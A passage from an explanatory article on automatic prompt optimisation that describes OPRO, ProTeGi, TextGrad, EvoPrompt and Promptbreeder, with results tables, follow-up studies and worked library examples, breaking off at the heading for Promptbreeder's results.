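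When the search is over numbers, a series of falling errors suggests which direction to try next. Prompt scores are less regular. With Google's PaLM 2-L as the task model, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8% on GSM8K and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the two, scored 49.4%. Yang and colleagues give this irregularity as the reason for writing several prompts at every step.

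### OPRO's results in 2023

The version of PaLM 2-L in these tests had not been trained to follow instructions, so the prompt formed the opening words of its answer. A related model that had been trained to follow instructions wrote the candidate prompts.

| Opening words | Origin | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | | 34.0% |
| Let's work this out in a step by step way… | APE, for InstructGPT | 58.8% |
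| Let's solve the problem. | Seed prompt | 60.8% |
| Let's think step by step. | Handwritten | 71.8% |
| Let's do the math! | OPRO, within six steps | 76.3% |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | OPRO, step 107 | 80.2% |

OPRO's best prompt beat the best handwritten one by 8 points. Most of the improvement came in the first six steps, and the next hundred added about 4 points. The best prompt's score of 80.2% is probably somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues report the prompt with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. The gap was smaller with text-bison, a model trained to follow instructions. OPRO's best prompt scored 68.5% on it, against 64.4% for "Let's think step by step", so instruction-trained models seem to depend less on a few opening words.

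Yang and colleagues also tested BIG-Bench Hard, 23 of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, with at most 50 training examples per task. OPRO's prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison, and the largest gains reached 50 points. The search used no separate validation set, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy.

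They then removed or changed parts of the meta-prompt on two tasks. Hiding the earlier prompts' scores while keeping their order made the results worse. Listing the best prompt last worked better than listing it first, perhaps because models tend to imitate the text closest to the end of their input. Removing the training examples made the results much worse, since the optimiser model then had little information about the task.

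### Does the history of scores help?

Yang and colleagues tested whether OPRO's repeated rounds help by having the optimiser model write 50 prompts at once, given only the seed prompt and its score. On GSM8K, none of the 50 beat the seed prompt, which scored 60.8% on the test set. OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, after trying about as many prompts. On a BIG-Bench Hard task about sports, the best of the 50 scored 80.0% on the test set, while OPRO reached 84.5% at its fourth step. That task has at most 200 test questions, so the difference is at most nine answers.

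APE and OPRO search differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict APE's finding that repeated search adds little. In APE's repeated search, the model is prompted to reword a good instruction without changing its meaning, while in OPRO it is prompted to write something different from everything already tried. APE's first batch also comes from examples of the task and often already contains a good instruction, whereas all 50 of OPRO's single-step prompts came from a request that showed one mediocre prompt. The comparison shows that OPRO beats a weak form of generate-and-select, but not whether the scores would help much after a strong first batch.

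Later tests of OPRO gave mixed results. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested it on GSM8K with one model both writing and following the prompts. The paper compared OPRO with the prompt "Let's think step by step", alone and with two worked examples.

| Model | Step by step | With two examples | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
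| Llama 2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

OPRO won with Gemini Pro, the strongest model, and with the weakest Llama. It lost with the other three, and for Llama 2 70B it chose "The correlation is present" as the opening of every answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to the weaker models' limited ability to optimise. Llama 2 13B also failed the straight-line test, where its output was a request for help with gradient descent that wasn't working.

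Final accuracy with Llama 2 13B also ranged from 10.4% to 31.2% across four wordings of OPRO's own request, so OPRO still depended on manual prompt writing, which it was meant to replace. With Gemini Pro, the search took 21 hours, compared with 4 hours for testing the handwritten phrase.

Scores give even a capable optimiser model little information about what to change. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that OPRO's prompts mostly kept the original's meaning and improved slowly on a task of judging how two statements relate. The seed prompt already scored 89.3 on that task, which left little room for improvement. In five short runs reported in *MAGE* (Singh, 2026), OPRO never replaced its seed prompt.

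An optimiser model may need less information beyond scores when its training has covered the task. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, built an optimiser that can inspect its failures, then removed the tools for doing so. With GPT-5 writing the prompts, the reduced version stayed competitive on public benchmarks but fell well behind on specialised business tasks. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had seen the public benchmarks often enough in training to write good prompts for them. Private tasks don't appear in the training data, so the optimiser model has to learn about them from the failures.

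## Written criticism as the signal for change

Someone improving a prompt by hand would normally read some of the wrong outputs and ask what the prompt failed to explain. APE and OPRO skip this step, since their optimiser models are not shown the task model's mistakes. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter et al., 2023) introduced ProTeGi (Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients), a search method based on those mistakes. A model reads the errors, writes down what is wrong with the prompt, and rewrites the prompt to address the criticism.

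The term "textual gradient" compares the criticism to the gradient used in training a neural network. That gradient shows how changing each weight would increase the error, and training moves the weights the other way. A textual gradient is a written description of what makes the prompt fail, and the rewrite is meant to remove that fault. Researchers have since extended the comparison to systems of many model calls, and some have tested whether the comparison is accurate.

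### How ProTeGi revises a prompt

The search starts from a seed prompt. From then on it carries up to four prompts, the beam, from one step to the next. Each step applies this procedure to every prompt in the beam:

1. Run the prompt on a minibatch of 64 training cases and collect the ones that the task model gets wrong.
2. Show the optimiser model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. Each reason is one textual gradient.
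3. For each reason, show the optimiser model the prompt, the errors and the reason, and ask for an improved prompt.
4. Ask for two paraphrases of each improved prompt.
5. Keep eight of the resulting prompts, chosen at random to limit the cost.

One group of four errors therefore yields four edits and eight paraphrases, or 12 candidates in all. The best four candidates from the whole beam then form the next beam. Pryzant and colleagues ran six steps and, in most experiments, used an early 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as both task model and optimiser model. The requests for reasons and edits were the same for every task.

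The optimiser model guesses why the prompt failed. The procedure tests only whether a prompt written in response scores better, not whether the guess is true. It also paraphrases each new prompt so that every idea is tried in three wordings, because a sound idea can fail in one wording and succeed in another.

### Spending rollouts with a bandit rule

A full beam produces up to 32 candidates per step, so testing each with 50 rollouts takes up to 1,600 rollouts, many of them on prompts that are plainly bad after the first ten. Pryzant and colleagues treated choosing among the candidates as a bandit problem, as Purohit and colleagues later did with worked examples. Each candidate is like a slot machine whose average payout, the candidate's true average score, is unknown. Each play runs the candidate on some randomly chosen training cases, and the aim is to find the best few candidates in as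 few plays as possible.

Their main rule uses an upper confidence bound, or UCB. In round $t$ it plays the candidate $p$ with the highest value of

$$Q_t(p)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(p)}}$$

where $Q_t(p)$ is the candidate's average score so far, $N_t(p)$ is the number of cases it has run on, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It is large for a candidate with few tests and shrinks as the tests add up, so the rule spends rollouts on candidates that either look good or might still turn out to be good. A larger $c$ favours the little-tested ones. Pryzant and colleagues set it to 2, which they describe as relatively high.

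UCB is usually used to maximise the total reward collected during testing, whereas only the final pick matters in prompt optimisation. In theory, successive rejects is better suited to that goal. It tests all the candidates, drops the worst, tests the rest on more cases and repeats. In the experiments, however, UCB did as well or better. The more important comparison was with giving every candidate an equal share of rollouts. On the two tasks that Pryzant and colleagues used for this test, every bandit rule scored higher with 25 rollouts per candidate than equal sharing did with 50.

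### One step on an invented task

Suppose a library wants to separate complaints from the other messages it receives. The seed prompt is "Is this message a complaint? Answer yes or no." On a minibatch of 12 messages, the task model gets two wrong. It answers "yes" to "The lift has stopped again, could someone take a look?", which staff count as a fault report. It also answers "no" to a sarcastic complaint, "Four weeks to answer one email. Most impressive."

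The optimiser model reads both errors and writes two criticisms. The first is that the prompt does not explain whether a fault report counts as a complaint, and the second is that it gives no warning about sarcasm. The optimiser model then writes one edit for each criticism and one paraphrase of each edit:

- **A:** Answer yes if the writer is unhappy with how the library has treated them. Fault reports are not complaints.
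- **B:** Answer yes only for dissatisfaction with the library's service, and no when the writer is just reporting something broken.
- **C:** Is this message a complaint? Remember that praise may be sarcastic. Answer yes or no.
- **D:** Decide whether the writer is complaining, perhaps through irony. Answer yes or no.

Each play runs one candidate on ten random training messages. To keep the numbers simple, $c$ is 1. The first four rounds play each candidate once, and the UCB rule chooses from round 5 onwards.

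| Candidate | Correct in first 10 | UCB value in round 5 | Messages run after 8 rounds | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.70 + 0.40 = 1.10 | 40 | 31 | 0.78 |
| B | 8 | 0.80 + 0.40 = 1.20 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| C | 6 | 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| D | 4 | 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |

In round 5 the rule plays B, which has the highest value, and B gets only six right. B's score falls to 0.70, and its bonus falls to 0.30 because it has now run on 20 messages. A's bonus has risen slightly to 0.42 because the round number has gone up, which puts A ahead by 1.12 to 1.00. A wins rounds 6, 7 and 8. If the search had stopped after ten messages each, B would have come first because of a lucky start.

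With a beam of two, the search keeps A and B, which contain the same rule in different words. After 20 rollouts it has lost the advice about sarcasm, although sarcastic complaints are a real problem for this prompt, and it will recover that advice only if such a message turns up among the errors again. GEPA's way of choosing prompts, which Agrawal and colleagues compared with beam search, is meant to avoid this kind of loss.

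### ProTeGi's results

Pryzant and colleagues tested four yes-or-no tasks:

- **Jailbreak:** whether a user's message is an attempt to make an AI system break its own rules (452 examples in several languages).
- **Ethos:** whether an online comment is hate speech (997 comments).
- **Liar:** whether a public statement is a lie, given its speaker and context (4,000 statements).
- **Sarcasm:** whether an Arabic comment is sarcastic (10,000 comments).

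The experiments used 50 development cases and 150 test cases for each task. Machine-learning engineers wrote the seed prompts in one quick pass, as a busy developer might. Averaged over three runs, ProTeGi improved on the seed prompts by 15.3%, and by 31% in the best case. It scored 3.9% higher than an APE-style search that only paraphrased prompts, and 8.2% higher than a method based on phrase edits. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, since the reported score is the best test score among the prompts in the final beam.

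A larger experiment gives better evidence of the value of criticism itself. It included 12 runs each of ProTeGi and the paraphrasing search, with six rollouts per candidate. ProTeGi's accuracy was higher on all four tasks, but by only 1 point on Ethos and Sarcasm and 2 points on Liar. On Jailbreak, ProTeGi reached 81% and the paraphrasing search 76%, a difference well beyond the variation between runs.

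The beam also helped a little. With the same total budget, ProTeGi scored 0.85 on Jailbreak, 0.67 on Liar and 0.88 on Sarcasm. A version that kept only the best prompt scored 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85, and one that wrote all its candidates in a single round scored 0.80, 0.63 and 0.87. Performance peaked after about three steps on every task. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the search then either overfitted, adapting to the training cases at the expense of new ones, or got stuck.

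The published examples include some poor criticism. For Jailbreak, one misclassified message asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The optimiser model criticised the prompt for focusing too narrowly on jailbreak attacks, and the edit told the task model to detect messages about child grooming, which is a different task. The scoring step exists to discard such edits.

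Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization*, ran ProTeGi again alongside its rivals on seven tasks.

| Task | Unoptimised prompt | APE | OPRO | ProTeGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar | 46.4 | 47.7 | 47.9 | 58.5 |
| Ethos | 93.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 96.5 |
| Arabic sarcasm | 83.7 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 84.1 |
| Following directions (BIG-Bench Hard) | 69.4 | 72.9 | 75.7 | 73.6 |
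| Turning data into sentences | 49.4 | 51.3 | 51.9 | 55.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.0 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 77.3 | 79.3 | 83.3 | 80.0 |

The criticism-based method, ProTeGi, was far ahead on Liar, where the labels depend on fact-checkers' judgements that a model can't easily guess from a short description. On the last two tasks and on following directions, which have clear right answers, it had no advantage over methods that did not use errors. Yan and colleagues also built a method that stores every useful criticism with a priority score for reuse, whereas ProTeGi discards criticism after one step. Their method reached 68.6 on Liar in about half as many steps, but it also keeps worked solutions that it can add to the prompt, so the stored criticism may not explain the whole gain.

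### TextGrad: criticism passed back through several steps

ProTeGi criticises one prompt directly, which leaves open the problem of credit assignment in systems with several model calls. Neural networks have the same difficulty, because an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Training handles this with the chain rule. If $x$ affects $y$ and $y$ affects the error $\mathcal{L}$, then

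$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x}$$

The calculation can therefore start at the error and work backwards one link at a time. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, copied this procedure in words, and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2025. For a prompt $\pi$ that produces an output $y$, which then receives an evaluation $\mathcal{L}$, the method makes three requests to a language model:

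1. Given the output and its evaluation, how should the output change? The reply takes the place of $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial y$.
2. Given the prompt, the output and the criticism of the output, how should the prompt change? The reply takes the place of $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi$.
3. Given the prompt and the criticism of it, write a new prompt. This takes the place of the update $\pi-\alpha\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi$, in which $\alpha$ is the step size.

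A longer system repeats the second request for each link. In general, the feedback on any piece of text $v$ in the system is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v}=\bigcup_{w\,\in\,\text{successors}(v)}\nabla_f\!\left(v,\,w,\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial w}\right)$$

The successors of $v$ are the texts that the system produces directly from it, and $f$ is the step that produces them, such as a model call. $\nabla_f$ is a request for criticism of $v$ in light of the successor $w$ and the criticism $w$ has already received. The symbol $\bigcup$ means that TextGrad collects all the criticisms and puts them one after another, where calculus would add numbers. A system with $n$ links needs at most $n$ extra calls per pass.

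For example, suppose a library assistant turns a question into a search query, searches the library's website, and writes an answer from the results. Asked when the Mill Road branch opens on Saturdays, it gives the central library's hours. The first criticism is that the answer should give the hours at Mill Road. Passed back one step, this becomes a criticism of the search query, "library Saturday opening hours", which should have named the branch. Passed back again, it becomes a criticism of the query-writing prompt, which should tell the model to copy any branch name from the question.

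TextGrad borrows other techniques from numerical training. It can process a minibatch by joining the criticisms from several cases. It also adapts momentum, a method in which past updates influence the next one, by showing the optimiser model earlier versions of the text. TextGrad can also revise things other than prompts, including computer code and the chemical formulas of candidate drugs.

In the prompt experiments, GPT-4o wrote the criticism and the new prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each run had 12 steps, with three training questions per step. The baseline was an optimiser from the DSPy library that chooses up to eight worked examples and does not change the instructions.

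| Task | Seed prompt | DSPy with worked examples | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The optimised GSM8K prompt tells the model to restate the problem, break it into smaller steps and check each calculation. This is general advice that a language model could have written without seeing any errors. After every step, the search also ran the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if the score improved. On the first two tasks, 12 steps took 36 rollouts for criticism and 1,200 for validation, so much of the procedure was selection, which has no counterpart in the chain rule.

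### The analogy as a testable claim

Melcer and colleagues framed the comparison as a hypothesis that text feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. If so, passing criticism back in stages should work better than asking directly for a better prompt, wrong labels should misdirect the search, and many passes over a few training cases should cause overfitting.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did all the jobs in their experiments, from answering the questions to rewriting the prompts. The three datasets were:

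- **Science questions:** GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions.
- **Logic puzzles:** Web of Lies, in which people accuse each other of lying and the model must work out who tells the truth, or answer "unknown" where nobody could tell.
- **Arithmetic:** problems with several steps and specially defined operations.

Each run had 30 training questions and made ten updates, each based on three of them. In unvalidated runs, every new prompt immediately replaced the old one, as new weights do in ordinary training. In validated runs, the optimiser model wrote three prompts at each update, and the best of them replaced the old one only if it scored higher on 50 validation questions. Validation uses so many tokens that Melcer and colleagues did only five validated runs per setting, compared with 30 unvalidated ones. Even so, their experiments would have cost about $42,500 at list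 prices.

Five runs are very few for results that vary this much. The main unvalidated comparisons, with 30 runs, had about a 79% chance of detecting a large real difference (0.8 standard deviations), but the validated ones, with five runs, had only about a 12% chance. Finding no significant difference in a validated comparison is therefore almost no evidence against a large effect. The unvalidated comparisons are much stronger evidence, although they could still miss small and medium effects.

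The table gives the p-values for the unvalidated runs. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Because Melcer and colleagues made several comparisons on each dataset, they required a p-value below 0.025 in the first row and below 0.0125 in the others.

| Comparison | Science questions | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic |
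|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of critiques against one-step rewrite | 0.33 | 0.004 (chain better) | 0.03 (one-step ahead) |
| Right against wrong labels, chain | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Right against wrong labels, one-step | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Right labels against none, chain | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.06 |
| Right labels against none, one-step | 0.87 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

The last four rows test only whether the correct labels were better, so a value near 1 means the setting expected to be worse scored higher.

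### The chain of critiques and the one-step rewrite

The one-step version shows the optimiser model the prompt, the questions, the outputs and the correct answers, and asks for a new prompt in a single request. The chain does the same job in TextGrad's three requests. The chain was significantly better only on the logic puzzles without validation. On the arithmetic without validation, the one-step version did better, but the difference fell just short of significance.

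A chain of critiques can still be useful because describing a problem before fixing it may help a model produce a better fix, just as reasoning before answering often improves its answers. This would help on some tasks and not others. The experiments also had only one prompt to optimise, so they did not test a system like the library assistant, where criticism has to pass through several modules and stage-by-stage feedback has most to offer.

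### Wrong labels and invented errors

Melcer and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in any comparison when they replaced every correct answer in the training data with a wrong or random one. They used the next option in the list for the science questions, a random answer for the logic puzzles, and the true number plus a random integer between −10 and 10 for the arithmetic. If criticism worked like a gradient, wrong labels would point the search away from the right answer.

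Their explanation is that the optimiser model rarely learns anything from a particular question. It mostly adds advice about formatting the answer, reasoning in steps, or not giving up too early, which it can draw from almost any set of attempts. Leaving out the labels altogether did lower performance on the logic puzzles. Claude often answered "unknown" too readily on these, and a random answer usually contains some definite yes or no, so even wrong labels may have discouraged the habit. One prompt that did especially well owed much of its gain to a false claim that the puzzles always have definite answers.

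Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, had earlier tried a different kind of corruption. They kept the correct labels but changed the task model's answers and presented the changed answers as its errors. GPT-4 wrote the criticism and Llama 2 70B was the task model. On three of four BIG-Bench tasks, ProTeGi did about as well with these invented errors as with real ones. On the fourth, counting objects, it did slightly worse.

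Ma and colleagues conclude that the optimiser model was largely guessing from its prior knowledge of the task. On the counting task, one of the most common complaints was that the target model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This complaint made up 20% of the criticisms for Llama 2 and 23% for GPT-3.5, although the two models are unlikely to share exactly the same faults. It still made up 12% when the errors were invented. GPT-4 sometimes repeated it when the prompt already covered the point. From the second step onwards, more than half of the criticisms repeated an earlier criticism of the same prompt.

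Wrong labels can do more harm in validation than in criticism. Melcer and colleagues used wrong training labels throughout and compared runs validated on correct data with runs validated on incorrect data. Incorrect validation data significantly lowered accuracy only for the chain of critiques on arithmetic. With five runs per setting, they could not rule out smaller losses elsewhere.

### Step size and repeated steps

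A gradient gives a direction, and the step size $\alpha$ determines how far to move. Text feedback has no obvious equivalent of the step size, and ProTeGi leaves the size of each edit to the optimiser model. In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead limited how many words the optimiser model could change. On four BIG-Bench Hard tasks, shrinking this limit over the course of the search raised average accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 points over having no limit. Shrinking the step size is also standard practice in training neural networks, as is starting with small steps and increasing them, but the latter made the prompt search results worse.

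Melcer and colleagues tested for overfitting by continuing the search for 100 steps, or ten passes over the 30 training questions. An ordinary network would fit such a small set more and more closely, but accuracy on the training questions stayed about where it had been after the first pass. When the labels were consistently wrong, the search did not fit them either. A prompt could list the answers to 30 questions, but the optimiser model seems to write general advice instead.

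These results differ from earlier ones. OPRO kept improving for more than a hundred steps, and ProTeGi's scores peaked after about three. Melcer and colleagues suggest that older models changed the prompt a little at a time or were more sensitive to exact wording, while a newer model writes a fairly complex prompt on its first attempt. Each long run was repeated only five times, on one model. *STEVE* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell over repeated rounds of criticism drawn from hard cases, so long searches may not always be as harmless as this one.

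### What validation contributes

Validation could improve a search by stopping a bad prompt from replacing a good one, which would matter most if criticism were a noisy gradient that sometimes pointed the wrong way. It could also give the search several chances at each step to find a much better prompt, in which case the optimiser model serves as a source of varied guesses, as it does in APE.

In the main experiments, validated runs were not significantly better than unvalidated ones in any setting, but each comparison had a statistical power of only 0.18. Melcer and colleagues therefore ran a larger study on the logic puzzles, in one setting where validation had helped. Instead of comparing each answer directly with the correct one, they had a second model score it from 0 to 100 and explain the score. They made 40 new runs without validation and 15 runs for each number of candidates per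 step from one to five.

Validation was significantly better than no validation with five candidates per step ($p=0.0014$), but not with one ($p=0.44$), when it can only accept or reject a change. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of candidates, though fairly weakly. In this setting, then, validation helped mainly by finding better prompts. The study covers only one task and one kind of feedback. Melcer and colleagues also note that the other explanation could still be right, because the 100-step runs plateaued early even though 100 steps should also have given many chances to find a good prompt.

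### Criticism without the gradient

Feedback can be useful without behaving like a gradient. In the same experiments, the chain of critiques beat asking for a better prompt without showing any examples. The difference was significant on the arithmetic, with and without validation, and on the logic puzzles without validation. Seeing the task and some attempts at it helped, even though the accuracy of the labels mattered little.

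Ma and colleagues found a similar benefit from separating the content of a prompt from its wording. With equal search budgets, an APE-style search that only paraphrased often matched ProTeGi. They then searched among paraphrases of the prompts that ProTeGi had produced after one or two steps of criticism. On most tasks, the best result beat both paraphrasing from the start and continuing with criticism. The criticism had added useful content, but the task model often did not follow the optimiser model's first wording of it well. They report the highest test scores from the best of three runs, so the sizes of the gains are unreliable.

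*APEER* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from an already good prompt, which other researchers had carefully written for sorting search results by relevance. On one standard test set, paraphrasing that prompt changed its score (out of 100) by between −0.1 and +0.3 points across GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Rewriting it from feedback, with a second stage that imitated good prompts and avoided bad ones, raised the score by 1.1 to 2.3 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain came from the feedback alone.

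Tang and colleagues found the opposite. They gave the optimiser model the current prompt and its score, with or without written reflection on the prompt's failures, in 15 combinations of models and other settings. Accuracy was lower with the reflection in all 15, by at most 2.1 points. They attribute this to the models' limited ability to reflect. Their newest optimiser model was GPT-4.

Whether criticism helps probably depends on how much the optimiser model already knows, as Dumitrescu and colleagues' results on private business tasks also suggest. Xu (2026) tested tasks that no model could know in advance in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*. In one, the task model had to label numbers red or blue according to a hidden odd-even rule that reversed about every 30 steps. One label in ten was wrong. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, scored 47.8% with a fixed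 prompt, about as well as guessing. TextGrad, which revised the prompt as the errors came in, scored 88.0%.

General advice about careful reasoning would not help with this task, because the current rule can only be learned from the feedback. Melcer and colleagues' result on wrong labels seems unlikely to carry over, since labels that were always wrong would teach the reverse of the rule. Even one wrong label can make the optimiser model rewrite a correct prompt, so Xu tried asking for a rewrite only after several recent errors had built up. On a larger model with the same share of wrong labels, this reached 89.7% accuracy with 10 calls to the optimiser model, while TextGrad reached 87.3% with about 35. The difference in accuracy is well within the variation between runs.

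## Mutation, crossover and selection among prompts

An optimiser model can also rewrite prompts without reading any criticism, as long as the search tries many rewrites and keeps the ones that score well. Evolutionary algorithms work this way. Engineers have used them since the 1970s on problems with no gradient to follow, and in 2023 two research groups applied them to prompts in EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder.

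The vocabulary comes from biology:

- The **population** is the set of prompts that the search holds at one time.
- **Fitness** is a prompt's score, usually averaged over a sample of labelled cases.
- **Mutation** changes one prompt into a new one.
- **Crossover** combines parts of two prompts, the parents, into a new prompt, their child.
- **Selection** decides which prompts become parents and which survive into the next round, or generation. It favours high fitness.

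### Why a language model does the editing

Traditional mutation and crossover treat a solution as a row of separate elements and change each one without regard to its neighbours. The words of a sentence depend on one another, so this usually breaks it. Suppose a library wants to pass each incoming message to the right team, and its search holds these two prompts:

- Read the message from a library user and say which team should handle it.
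- Sort this message into loans, events or buildings. Answer with one word.

A traditional crossover cuts two prompts at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, a cut after the seventh word gives "Read the message from a library user buildings. Answer with one word." The resulting prompt is ungrammatical and no longer lists the teams.

*EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to perform crossover and mutation. The request describes the operation step by step and includes one worked example. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm still chooses the parents and the survivors. EvoPrompt has two versions, each based on a different standard algorithm.

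### EvoPrompt as a genetic algorithm

The search starts with ten prompts, some written by people and some by a language model. It picks two parents by "roulette wheel", which gives prompt $i$ a chance proportional to its score $s_i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j}$$

With three prompts scoring 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the chances are 40%, 35% and 25%. The optimiser model then crosses the parents and mutates the result. With the two library prompts, it might write:

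- **After crossover:** Read the message from a library user and sort it into loans, events or buildings.
- **After mutation:** Read what the library user has written and choose the team that can solve the problem: loans, events or buildings.

The child prompt is fluent and names the teams, but it has lost the request for a one-word answer. The optimiser model's input didn't indicate whether that request mattered, so the only way to find out is to score the child. Once the search has produced ten children, it pools them with the ten old prompts and keeps the best ten.

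The method of choosing parents mattered little. Choosing them at random instead of by roulette wheel lowered the score by 1.2 points on a sentiment task and 0.1 on a text-simplification task. The roulette wheel gives prompts with similar scores nearly equal chances. If ten prompts score between 0.60 and 0.75, each has a chance of roughly 9% to 11%. Most of the selection pressure comes from dropping the ten worst prompts.

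### EvoPrompt as differential evolution

Differential evolution was designed for lists of numbers. For each member $x$ of the population, it takes three others, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and computes

$$y=a+F\,(b-c)$$

where $F$ is a fixed scaling factor. It then builds a trial solution by taking some numbers from $x$ and the rest from $y$, and replaces $x$ if the trial scores higher. The difference $b-c$ sets the size of the step, so the search moves boldly while the population is varied and cautiously once its members are alike.

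Guo and colleagues translated each part into an instruction for the optimiser model, with the best current prompt as $a$. On the library task, one step might run as follows:

1. **Compare two random prompts.** $b$ is "Read the message and choose a team: loans, events or buildings. Answer with one word." $c$ is the same except that it ends "Explain your choice." Only the endings differ.
2. **Mutate the parts that differ.** The endings become "Give only the team's name" and "Think of a reason first".
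3. **Combine them with the best prompt.** $a$ is "Decide which team can solve the user's problem: loans, events or buildings." The result $y$ is "Decide which team can solve the user's problem: loans, events or buildings. Think of a reason first, then give only the team's name."
4. **Cross the result with $x$.** $x$ is "You work at a library's front desk. Sort this message into loans, events or buildings." The trial prompt is "You work at a library's front desk. Decide which team can solve the user's problem: loans, events or buildings. Think of a reason first, then give only the team's name."

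If $x$ labels 19 of 30 validation messages correctly and the trial prompt 24, the trial takes its place.

Mutation leaves the shared parts alone because the prompts in the population have survived selection, so whatever they have in common has probably helped. They may also share it only because they descend from the same ancestor. In a test on sorting sentences into subjective and objective, mutating everything instead of only the differences lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 69.9%. Using a random prompt in place of the best one lowered it by about as much.

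### EvoPrompt's results in 2023

Guo and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the optimiser model. The task models were GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7b, a small open model trained to follow instructions. The table gives Alpaca's accuracy on five of the seven classification tasks. The search methods' figures are averages over three runs.

| Task | Handwritten | APE | ProTeGi | EvoPrompt, genetic | EvoPrompt, differential |
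|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades | 93.7% | 93.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% | 94.8% |
| Film reviews, five grades | 42.9% | 46.3% | | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| News topics | 70.6% | 71.8% | | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Types of question | 50.6% | 58.7% | | 64.0% | 63.7% |
| Subjective or objective | 49.8% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 75.6% |

The gains were largest where the handwritten prompt did badly, and they depend on which handwritten prompt is used as the baseline. On the five-grade reviews, a prompt from another public collection scored 48.6%, which reduces the gain to just over one percentage point.

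Guo and colleagues compared evolved prompts with "Let's think step by step" on 22 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, using GPT-3.5 as the task model and three worked examples in each prompt. Prompts evolved by differential evolution scored 3.5 points higher on average and 25 points higher at most. For the genetic algorithm, the average gain was 2.5 points and the largest was 15. These results come from a single run, and the 50 cases used to choose the prompts came from the test set, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

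The starting population also affects the outcome. When Guo and colleagues started with their ten worst prompts for the five-grade reviews, the genetic algorithm reached 47.8% and differential evolution 48.6%, compared with 49.6% for both when they started with their ten best.

### Promptbreeder: evolving the instructions for mutation

EvoPrompt's requests to the optimiser model never change, whereas *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) lets the search improve those requests too. Each member of its population normally contains two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting the task prompts. The task model answers the question using the first task prompt, then uses the second to produce the final answer from that response.

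If $P$ is a task prompt, $M$ a mutation prompt and $H$ a fixed "hyper-mutation" prompt, the two levels of change are

$$P'=\text{LM}(M+P),\qquad M'=\text{LM}(H+M)$$

where LM is the language model and the plus sign joins two texts. In the library's case, $P$ might be "Sort the message into loans, events or buildings" and $M$ "Explain the instruction to a new volunteer". The model could then write, as $P'$, "Decide who should get this message. Loans deals with borrowing, events with talks and clubs, buildings with anything broken." One version of $H$ is "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", which might turn $M$ into "Explain the instruction to a new volunteer in one sentence, with an example". The search applies the new mutation prompt to $P$ straight away. A mutation prompt has no score of its own, so it survives only if the task prompts in its unit do well.

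Promptbreeder needs only a short description of the problem to start. It combines this description with randomly chosen mutation prompts and "thinking styles", such as "Let's think step by step", to write a population of 50 units. Some mutation prompts are deliberately odd, including "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"

The search then runs binary tournaments, in which it picks two units, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It picks the mutation at random from nine kinds. Besides changes at the two levels above, the model can continue a list of the population's prompts, continue the history of past winners, or infer an instruction from a correct worked answer, much as APE does. One time in ten, crossover also replaces the current task prompt with one from another unit.

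### Promptbreeder's results in 2023

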